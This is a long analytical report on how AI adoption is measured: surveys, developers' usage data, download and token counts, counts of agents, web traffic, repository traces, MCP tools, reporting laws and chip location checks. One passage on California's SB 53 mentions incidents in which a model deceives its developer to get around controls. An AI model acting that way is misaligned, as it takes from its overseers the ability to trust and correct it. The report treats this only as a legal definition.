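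Eurostat found that only about 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025. Its figure covers all firms with at least ten employees, most of which are small, whereas consultancy surveys tend to reach managers at larger companies. Both kinds of figure can be right. For example, suppose there are 90 firms with 20 employees each and ten with 1,000 each, and that 15% of the small firms and 90% of the large ones use AI. Then only 22.5% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 79% of the workers.

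Official surveys are slower, and their definitions also change. In its business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about AI used in any business function. The new question suits AI better because firms often use it first for office work, but the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

### What developers publish about their users

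AI developers have records of what people typed, which pollsters and telemetry providers lack. Anthropic's Economic Index uses an AI system to sort a sample of Claude conversations by the occupational task they resemble, without staff reading them. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in 2025. These reports can show that people use AI to debug a program or draft a complaint, details that poll respondents would struggle to recall.

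Each report describes one company's customers. In March 2026, according to Ipsos, 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% had used Google's Gemini and 3% had used Claude. Claude's users therefore made up about 6% of weekly AI users. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so a high share of coding in Anthropic's data is weak evidence of what most people do with AI.

Results also depend on whether a tracker counts people or conversations. A share of conversations gives most weight to heavy users, because a programmer who starts 200 conversations in a week counts as much as 100 people who start two each. OpenAI found that more than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in mid-2025 were unrelated to work. In Epoch AI's March poll, half of the employed people who used AI did so at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The two results are compatible because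 OpenAI's study counted messages instead of people and left out business accounts, where work is concentrated.

The company also chooses the categories. Anthropic divides conversations into "automation", in which the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", in which the user works on it with Claude. The distinction is useful, but a conversation doesn't show what the user did afterwards. A lawyer who asks for a complete contract and then spends a day rewriting it would look like automation. Outsiders can't easily test other categories because they don't have the conversations, and publishing them would violate users' privacy.

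### Open-weight models on private servers

Surveys, telemetry and developers' records can all miss private deployment, which is AI used where neither the public nor, often, the model's developer can observe it. A typical case is a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Its staff use an internal web address that isn't on Microsoft's list, and the model's developer receives no data. A survey can still record this use if the doctors answering it realise that the hospital's assistant is an AI service.

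The nearest thing to a tracker of open-weight model use is the download counter on Hugging Face, where many developers publish these models. One download may serve nobody or a million people. A hospital could download a model once, copy it to 50 servers and offer it to 10,000 employees. A programmer's automatic test might download the same model every night and then delete it, adding 365 downloads a year but no users.

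Downloads of a single model can also be split across several counters. Other developers often publish compressed copies of a popular model that run on cheaper hardware, and each copy has its own counter. Adding the counters together captures more of the activity but double-counts people who tried several copies. A sudden increase in downloads after a release is good evidence that developers are interested, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many people use the model six months later.

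Traffic through model marketplaces is a better proxy for continuing use. OpenRouter, for example, passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. But a firm that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need a marketplace, so this traffic leaves out self-hosted deployments. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare or switch models, and they may favour cheap ones. Token counts also measure how much work models do rather than how many people use them. An automated program that processes 50 million tokens a day produces as much traffic as 10,000 people who use 5,000 each.

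Hardware sets only a very loose upper limit on how many copies of a large model can be running. One copy of Kimi K3 takes up about 5.6 terabytes, so it needs at least 70 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The roughly 5.8 million H100e outside the five largest owners at the end of 2025 could have held up to about 80,000 copies. The real number is surely far lower, since those chips are also used for other work. This limit doesn't apply to many smaller models, which can run on an ordinary laptop.

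### Contracts under which the developer keeps no data

Some businesses use a model through its developer's servers under a contract that forbids the developer from storing what they send or receive. The developer still knows who the customer is and how many tokens to bill for, but its usage reports can't describe what these businesses use the model to do. Firms that insist on such terms often handle medical records, legal cases or financial data, so the reports may understate how much AI is used in those fields.

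The same revenue can come from very different numbers of users, so revenue, the obvious proxy for how many people use AI, can mislead. Suppose two companies each spend $1 million at a price of $10 per million tokens, which buys each of them 100 billion tokens. The first uses its tokens for 50 million short answers to customers' questions, at 2,000 tokens each, and the second for 500,000 long programming tasks, at 200,000 tokens each. The first company may be serving millions of people and the second a few hundred engineers.

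Discounts make the conversion even less certain. When a cloud company resells the model, the developer may know even less about who uses it. A count of business customers doesn't help much, because an insurer that puts a model into an app for five million policyholders counts as one customer.

### AI inside other software

Many people use AI without opening a separate AI product. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft's indicator leaves out AI features in other programs, such as office software and company systems. AIport gives examples of such features from outside the United States, including the Yuanbao assistant in the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI in Russia's Yandex Browser.

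Pew's data give a minimum size for this group in the United States. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Even if every chatbot user also reads the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. That is about 29 million people, assuming roughly 265 million adults.

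Surveys such as Pew's come closest to tracking embedded AI, but they capture only the uses that people recognise. Most people know when they are talking to ChatGPT, but fewer could say whether a language model wrote the reply from their bank or sorted their job application.

The usual proxy is the number of people who use the host software, which can be far too high. If a company adds an AI button to a program with 100 million users and 5% of them press it, the feature has five million users, but the company can truthfully announce that it is available to 100 million. Licence counts can also be too high, because an employer may buy an AI assistant for every member of staff and find that most never open it. Counts can be too low when AI works automatically. A bank could use a model to screen every customer's payments for fraud, but a survey would count this as one organisation using AI in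 one business function.

Whether people such as customers whose payments a model has checked should count as AI users depends on the purpose of the figure. A count of people who have learned to work with AI should exclude them, but an estimate of how many people an error in that model could harm should include them all.

### Military and intelligence use

No public tracker measures how much armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. The OECD's policy database lists strategies and programmes, but a published strategy doesn't show what is in operation. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

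Procurement records are the main proxy for uncounted deployments. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined $800 million is the most the Pentagon could spend under these contracts, not what it had spent. The announcement also didn't show how many analysts would use the models or for what.

Public records can understate AI use as well as exaggerate it. If a defence contractor builds a commercial model into a larger system, the public record names the contractor and perhaps the system, but not the model. Classified contracts don't appear at all. An army can also download an open-weight model and run it on an isolated network without signing a contract, which adds at most one to a public download count.

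## The number of AI agents

A survey counts each person once, however many chatbots they use, but AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have no equally obvious unit to count. One agent can start others, stop them minutes later and do all its work under a human's name. Published counts range from 30 to more than 100,000, mostly because organisations count different things.

### Five units

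The word "agent" can refer to any of these:

- a product, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code
- a configured agent, meaning a product that someone has set up with particular instructions, tools and permissions (a shop's returns assistant, for example)
- a running instance, or one copy of an agent at work at a given moment
- an account or identity under which an agent acts
- a completed task

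Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to update an old program. The agent divides the work and starts twenty helpers, which run for ten minutes and then stop. They all act through the programmer's account.

| Unit | Count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | Every helper is a copy of the same tool |
| Configured agent | 1 or 2 | 2 if the helpers have their own standing instructions |
| Running instance | 21 at the peak, 0.15 on average over the day | 21 instances × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes |
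| Account | No new ones | All the work appears under the programmer's name |
| Completed task | 1 or 20 | One request from the programmer, or twenty assignments |

There is more than one correct way to count AI agents. If a thousand programmers each ran 21 instances for ten minutes at random times during one day, 21,000 instances would exist that day, but only about 146 would be running at an average moment.

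### Products and configured agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 products. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation and handle a variety of tasks. In practice, it had to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and have write access to a computer. It also had to be publicly available, be usable without programming skills and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 Google searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

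The AI Agent Index site lists 30 products. The researchers started with 95 candidates, and another public list they consulted has more than 600, so the figure of 30 depends more on how strict the tests for inclusion are than on how many products exist. The tests exclude agents that companies use only internally and tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Five of the 30 products belong to OpenAI, and one of these, the browser ChatGPT Atlas, was due to close in August 2026.

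The index is more useful as a record of what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each product, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227. The gaps were largest for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. They relied on public documents and didn't test the products, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. They also asked the developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

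Some of these gaps make agents harder to count from outside. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documentation that the agent identifies itself as an AI to users or third parties by default. Only seven products publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check, and six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) from Salesforce, which sells business software, counts the agents that businesses have configured and activated on its Agentforce platform. The average organisation in the data runs 13 agents, and that average nearly tripled in a year.

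Salesforce's average covers only businesses that had agents in use every month from February 2025 to April 2026. It excludes companies that gave up on agents or started later. Suppose Salesforce had 10,000 customers, of which 1,000 met this condition and averaged 13 agents each, while the rest averaged one. The total would be 22,000 agents, but multiplying 13 by all the customers would give 130,000.

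The number of configured agents can also grow much more slowly than the work they do. According to Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, actions per account grew by 31% a month over 15 months, which compounds to about 57-fold. The number of agents tripled over a slightly different period, so counting agents misses most of that growth.

Salesforce also counts completed work, in "Agentic Work Units", each of which can be a task reasoned through, a decision or an action. It reported 734 million of them as of April 2026, but doesn't make clear whether this is a monthly figure or a running total. If it is a running total and output had always grown at the reported 15% a month, April alone would account for about 96 million. The units also vary in size, since looking up an order and resolving a complaint could each count as one.

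### Registered identities

HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports the largest published count, 104,504 agents in March 2026, by combining 15 public registries. At least 16% of these entries aren't agents. Of these non-agents, 16,510 come from PulseMCP, which lists programs that give agents access to tools, and 535 come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. The five entries with the highest trust scores are all language models from Google and xAI.

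Many of the others are identities that someone has registered, including 18,344 on the Ethereum blockchain. HOL doesn't report how many of these have done anything recently, so many could be dormant. A developer who registers 500 test agents and never uses them adds 500 to the total. The total leaves out the programmer's twenty helpers. HOL may also count an agent several times if it appears in several registries.

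### Bots and agents on the web

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Cloudflare's network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. The French technology company Thales estimates that bots account for 53% of traffic and that they overtook people in 2023.

A bot is any automated visitor, including the crawlers that search engines have used for decades. News reports often confuse bots with agents. Wheatley (2026) reported the milestone under the headline *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's own blog, also calls it a threshold for "agent traffic". Yet it reports that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare can identify are for AI training, in which a crawler copies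 pages for a developer's dataset and doesn't carry out a task for a user. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) more carefully describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

The term "AI bot" is much broader than "agent". Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* uses it for programs that scan websites to collect data. These bots made an average of 4.2% of webpage requests in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*.

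The security company HUMAN Security separates agents from other AI traffic. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports the company's figures for December 2025: agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, training crawlers 74%, and scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products, 24%.

A company spokesman gave a similar figure, "about 2%", but MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) presents it as a share of all the traffic the company observes. Agents can't make up 2% of all traffic if they make up only 1.7% of the AI-driven part, so the spokesman probably meant AI-driven traffic. Multiplying the 1.7% by Cloudflare's 4.2% suggests that agents made roughly one in 1,400 webpage requests at the end of 2025. The two companies see different websites and define their categories differently, so this estimate gives only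 the order of magnitude.

Agent traffic has grown quickly from that low level. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) cites HUMAN Security's figure of 7,851% growth in a year, or about 80-fold. Growth was much slower by the following summer. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 14.8% in June and fell 3.8% in July.

HUMAN Security mostly sees agents that browse for consumers, because its data come from its customers' websites. In July, 99% of the agent traffic it observed went to media, shopping and travel sites. Perplexity's Comet browser produced 47% of the traffic and Claude's browser extension 24%. Coding agents that run only on a programmer's computer would not appear in the data.

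Identification can also miss agents or attribute requests to the wrong source. Osmonbekov reports that agentic browsers that behave like people often get past the usual filters. PPC Land reports that many requests that carry the names of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots come from somewhere else. HUMAN Security cautions that its data show trends among the interactions it has verified, not all agent activity. In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced new tools for website owners to see and control personal agents.

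Even if trackers identified agent traffic better, they couldn't work out the number of agents or tasks from the number of requests. An agent that compares prices at thirty shops might open 200 pages, while one that books a table might open five. Each completes one task, but the first generates 40 times as much traffic.

### Traces in software repositories

Programmers keep detailed records of changes to their code, so researchers can look for agents in those records without relying on a company's data. The records include commits, which are saved sets of changes, and pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. The project's maintainers can review the changes before merging them.

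Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- commits from an agent's own bot account
- standard phrases that an agent adds to the message describing a commit
- a tag that an agent adds to the human author's name
- configuration files that tell an agent how to work on a project

A search of the archive's October 2025 edition for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. According to Khosravani and Mockus, most adoption studies look for bot accounts, so such studies could miss 97% of these commits.

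Claude Code can be detected without combining methods. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common, which implies that searching commit messages alone would have found about 844,000, or 99% of the total. Searching for the bot account alone was a bad choice for this agent. For Aider, another coding agent, the author's name is the best clue.

Khosravani and Mockus call the combined total a lower bound because some commits may carry no trace, but it may also include false matches. When they checked samples by hand, about 78% of message matches in that edition were genuine, excluding one agent whose search pattern they later corrected. If that rate held for Claude Code, about 660,000 of its matches would be genuine, which is still 23 times the number found through the bot account. The rate is an average over several agents, and Claude Code's may be higher because its signature is distinctive.

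The study then compared commits with AIDev, a separate dataset of pull requests by agents.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex dominates counts of pull requests but barely appears in counts of commits. Codex and Cursor work in the cloud and submit pull requests. When maintainers accept a pull request, they often squash its commits into a single commit, which erases the agent's name from the commit record. Claude Code usually commits directly. The pull request dataset, AIDev, covers December 2024 to July 2025, a shorter period than the commit data, but the contrast remains when both are limited to those months. Commits from that period showed Claude Code use in 7,102 repositories, and the pull request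 data missed 79% of them.

What agents seem to do also depends on whether researchers count pull requests or commits. Devin appears often in both, so Khosravani and Mockus could compare its work under the same classification. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A survey could therefore conclude that Devin adds features more often than it fixes bugs, or the reverse, depending on which record it used.

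Another group of projects can be found by their configuration files. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 64% of those also had commits with Claude's signature. The others may use Claude without leaving a signature, or they may have added the file and never used Claude.

Counting commits is closer to counting completed tasks than counting agents. The programmer's twenty helpers might produce twenty commits, or one if the programmer combines their work before saving it. The archive also covers mostly open-source projects, so it misses agents working on private code, such as a bank's. For tracking trends, the AI share of activity is more useful than the total number of AI commits. In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity (excluding conventional bots) in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

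### Tools that let agents act

The tools built for agents can show what agents are able to do, even when nobody can count the agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. A developer packages one or more tools in a program called an MCP server. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers on public sites and kept the 19,388 that were genuine and listed their tools clearly. These servers contained 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

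A language model sorted the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it, and those that change something, such as editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein then used monthly downloads to estimate use. The share of downloads for tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

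As with open-weight models, download counts don't show how much anyone uses a tool after installing it. Stein found download data for only 3,854 servers, and tools that run remotely or that companies keep private are missing. Stein therefore relies on trends and shares instead of absolute numbers, and warns that the data may show what developers are trying out more than what they use routinely.

The 65% figure also depends on Stein's choice to count each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a server has one tool that reads files and nine that change them, a download adds nine uses to the "action" total even if the agent only reads files.

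HUMAN Security's data suggest that agents have the ability to act much more often than they use it. A tool that controls a browser counts as an action tool, but 76% of the agent activity HUMAN Security observed in July 2026 was on product and search pages, and only 2.6% involved checkout or payment. Stein's data and HUMAN Security's cover different agents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stein's result is good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to change things, but weaker evidence of how often agents use that power.

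This kind of tracking can still provide an early warning. Stein found 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator can act on that trend without knowing how many agents exist, for example by asking payment companies what share of their transactions agents make. The method will become less useful if agents increasingly write their own tools. It also reveals little about general tools such as browsers, which an agent can use to read the news or empty a bank account.

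### An upper bound from tokens

Agents built on language models have to generate tokens to do anything, so the number of tokens a company processes limits how many agents can be working at once. In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. In a 30-day month, that is:

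3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 billion tokens a second

Suppose a working agent writes 50 tokens a second without pausing. If every token in Google's total were agent output, the total would correspond to 24 million agents running constantly. The table shows how much lower the number is under other assumptions.

| Share of tokens that are agent output | Streams at 50 tokens a second | Streams at 200 tokens a second |
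|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 million | 6 million |
| 15% | 3.6 million | 900,000 |
| 5% | 1.2 million | 300,000 |
| 1% | 240,000 | 60,000 |

Google doesn't publish the share, and outsiders can't easily work it out. Google's total doesn't separate the tokens that models read from those they write, and agents read a great deal. If an agent rereads 50,000 tokens of code and notes before writing 500, only about 1% of its tokens are output. The total also includes other uses of Google's models, such as the AI summaries in its search results, which have more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

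Pichai also gave figures for two parts of this total. The programming interfaces through which outside developers and businesses use Google's models process about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the total. Some of this traffic comes from agents and some from simpler programs that translate or classify text. Google's internal tools for software developers process more than 3 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the total. Much of that is probably agent work, though again most of the tokens may be text that agents read rather than write.

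Requests in which models call tools accounted for about 15% of tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to a study that Stein cites. OpenRouter mostly serves developers, so the share across all of Google's products could be much lower. The 15% also counts more than output tokens. The 5% row is therefore an illustration, and nobody outside Google can say whether it is too high or too low.

Google's models could have been writing at most 24 million streams of text at once in May, at 50 tokens a second each. The number of agents in the world could be higher, because other companies run agents too, and an agent writes nothing while it waits for a web page to load or a person to reply. If agents write for only a tenth of the time they are open, 1.2 million streams would correspond to 12 million open agents.

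### Which count suits which question

For security, accounts and permissions usually matter more than the number of instances. If a programmer's account can delete a customer database, one agent using that account is enough to destroy it. A company would therefore learn more from listing the accounts its agents can use, and what each account can reach, than from counting instances. The number of instances does matter when the danger is speed, because twenty agents can search for weaknesses in twenty systems at the same time. To calculate how often agents cause harm, researchers would need the number of tasks or actions agents perform, which existing registries of agent incidents don't include.

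Economists studying labour need a count of completed tasks, preferably weighted by how long each would take a person. Suppose one agent looks up 1,000 orders, which would take a person a minute each, and another completes ten programming tasks that would take a person four hours each. The first agent has completed 100 times as many tasks but saved about 17 hours of human work, compared with 40 for the second.

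Estimating the dollar value of agents' work has so far given no firmer answer than counting them. In Osmonbekov's report, the research company PitchBook estimates that agents handle about $200 billion of work, or about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion that could plausibly go to them. The startup Forsy values the output of deployed agents at $36 billion a year. The two companies define the quantity differently, and neither figure could be derived from a count of agents.

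Regulating agents as a population, as governments do drivers or doctors, depends on individual agents lasting long enough to have a record. A driver who loses a licence is the same person the next day. But when a programmer's twenty helper agents shut down after ten minutes, the programmer can immediately start twenty identical ones. The account, the person or company responsible for it, and the underlying model all last longer, so a rule for one of those would be easier to enforce than a rule for each instance.

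Agent counts can also make agents seem more independent of each other than they are. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model can affect every agent built on it. If a million agents were split equally among three models, one faulty update could change the behaviour of about 333,000 agents at once. To judge that risk, a regulator needs to know how much agent activity depends on each model.

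### Is a headcount worth having?

The main argument against a headcount is that it depends on how developers organise the work. Twenty agents that each write for ten minutes at 50 tokens a second produce 600,000 tokens. One agent could produce the same amount in 200 minutes. The work and computing would be about the same, but the peak number of agents would be twenty times as high with the team. If developers switched from single agents to teams, a global headcount could multiply without agents doing any more work.

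Measuring computing power avoids this problem because the total changes little when the work is divided among more agents. It also connects to the data that trackers already have on chips. But it is a poor measure of consequences, since an agent might need only a few hundred tokens to transfer a million dollars and millions of tokens to write a program that nobody uses. The same computing power also supports more work as models become more efficient, so the amount of work agents do could grow rapidly while computing power stays flat.

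Stein recommends measuring what agents do on software platforms, in markets and in payment systems, which is closer to what most people want to know. Within a single system, where total activity is known, this can show the agents' share. For example, Osmonbekov reports that agents' share of requests to the brokerage company Alpaca's programming interface rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. But actions vary enormously in importance, and a company can't always tell whether a customer or the customer's agent acted. Stein suggests recording details such as whether an action can be reversed.

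A headcount is still useful where many agents might act at the same moment. Stein gives the examples of banking agents that all withdraw money at once and agents that flood an emergency phone line. A bank preparing for simultaneous withdrawals needs to know the largest number of agents that could be active at once, which an annual total of transactions wouldn't show. It could estimate that number from its own records if agents identified themselves. A worldwide count would be much harder to produce. It would also be less useful, because it would combine agents that can move money with agents that can only summarise a web page.

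## Who could supply the missing data

Somebody already has most of the data that public trackers lack. For example, Google knows what share of its tokens comes from agents, and an electricity company knows how much power an unmarked building draws. The table shows who holds the data for each gap, who could require them to report it, and how much of it the public would see.

| Gap | Who holds the data | Who could compel reports | Would the public see them? |
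|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Their developers | California; New York from January 2027; the EU, mainly for models that go on sale there | Mostly not, apart from yearly totals of serious incidents |
| Private deployments | The organisations that run the models; cloud companies know who rents the chips | Statistical offices; regulators of banks, hospitals and other sectors | Yes, as survey totals, but not for armed forces |
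| Agents | Agent developers; the websites and payment companies that agents use | Regulators, each within its own sector | Only if a company or regulator publishes totals |
| Smuggled chips | Chipmakers and server makers know the first buyer; customs services know the declared route | The US Commerce Department; customs services | Rarely, outside court cases |
| Hidden sites | Owners, electricity companies and permit offices | Energy regulators and planning authorities | Permits often, electricity contracts seldom |

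### What developers must already report

Developers of the largest models already have reporting duties in the European Union, China and California, and New York's begin in January. The EU's duties come from its AI Act and from a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. China's come from its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. California's come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

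| Rules | What developers report | To whom and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models that reach 10²⁵ FLOP; technical documentation; under the Code, a risk report on each such model | European Commission, within two weeks; its AI Office, on request; risk reports by the time of release | A list of models with systemic risk; a summary of each model's training data |
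| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use; critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks; a report on each released model; anonymised yearly information on incidents |
| RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, normally every three months; incidents within 72 hours; the statement every two years | Safety frameworks; a report on each released model; a yearly report from 2028 |
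| China's interim measures | A security assessment and details of the service | The cyberspace regulator, before launch | Names of registered services and their providers |

The EU's rules come closest to what a tracker of training compute needs. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, so officials can learn of a model before training ends. The developer must also document training compute, the number of parameters and energy use, but it hands over the documentation only if the authorities ask. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025, including any of the 33 on Epoch AI's list that were on sale there.

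The Commission's public list will not exactly match the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it. The Act also does not require the list to give training compute. Even so, the list could settle some of the 22 cases that Epoch AI could not decide.

The Act mostly leaves out models that a company never sells, because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Code covers some internal use indirectly. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's report on a model must describe how the company uses it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The company sends the report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

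SB 53 directly covers internal models. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

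A developer can comply without giving the state anything a tracker could count, because the law doesn't require it to report how many internal models it has, how they score on tests or how far ahead of public models they are. It can also replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by writing to the office. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a secure portal for sending them.

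The public reports on released models must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but need not give training compute. They may still help trackers cover restricted releases. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, a company that offers a large enough model to a few selected customers has to publish a report on it. The Anthropic model behind the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture would need a report if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the startup was doing more than evaluating it.

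California's annual incident data, due from January 2027, will probably cover few cases. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would not obviously meet any of the four, so California's figures will not be comparable with the hundreds of cases in public incident databases.

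New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has the same thresholds as California's but gives its regulator more power. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different reporting schedule, and the regulator can share summaries about internal use with other government bodies.

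The office's yearly report can also include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", provided that it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. The office could therefore publish, for example, how far internal models are typically ahead of public ones. The law doesn't require developers to report this, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the regulator may add reporting or publication requirements, though it's not yet clear whether it will.

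California and New York both cover internal use under a separate duty. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most uses of the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The two states ruled out that reading in their own laws by defining deployment as access for third parties. This makes the laws clearer, but it keeps nearly all information about internal models confidential.

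China is the only one of the four that runs a public register of AI services. Its regulator had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, though several services can run on one model. China's generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so the register leaves out internal models and most private deployments.

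### The American rule that never took effect

The United States once planned a register of AI models and computing sites, including undisclosed sites. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the rule never took effect.

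The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. A site full of B200 chips would reach it with roughly 42 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI thinks its search may miss many sites below 100 MW. The reports would have been confidential, so Epoch AI could not have copied them into its database. But the government could have published a national total, giving a count instead of an estimate for the country with most of the known capacity.

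### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 proposal that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In July, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

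These are still proposals, so the state duties remain in force. A federal law could give trackers more data than the states do, because mandatory audits would check what companies report. It could also give them less if it dropped the regular reports on internal use.

Each state's office may already accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own rules for reporting incidents, without a new act of Congress. This option doesn't cover the summaries about internal use. New York would still receive a copy of each federal incident report, but California's law doesn't require one.

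### Chip location checks

A chipmaker can record each chip's serial number and first buyer, but these records don't show where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check a chip's location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections of facilities, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips themselves.

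A location signal works by timing. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = reply time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. That fits a data centre just across the border in Malaysia and rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise any computer in Malaysia could answer for it. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network can cause the delay. An inspector would have to follow up on any chip that doesn't reply, because someone may have unplugged it or moved it to an isolated network.

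The industry disputes whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. The physics of using timing to show distance is simple, so the doubts are more likely to be about security, cost and old chips.

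The text that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow, and notes that the text allows "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler bring chips back before each visit. Random visits avoid this problem, and inspectors can get a good estimate of how many chips are missing by checking a small sample. Suppose a company has bought 50,000 chips and inspectors ask to see 500, chosen at random by serial number. If 20 are missing, the best estimate is that 4% of all the chips, or 2,000, are missing, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,200 to 3,000.

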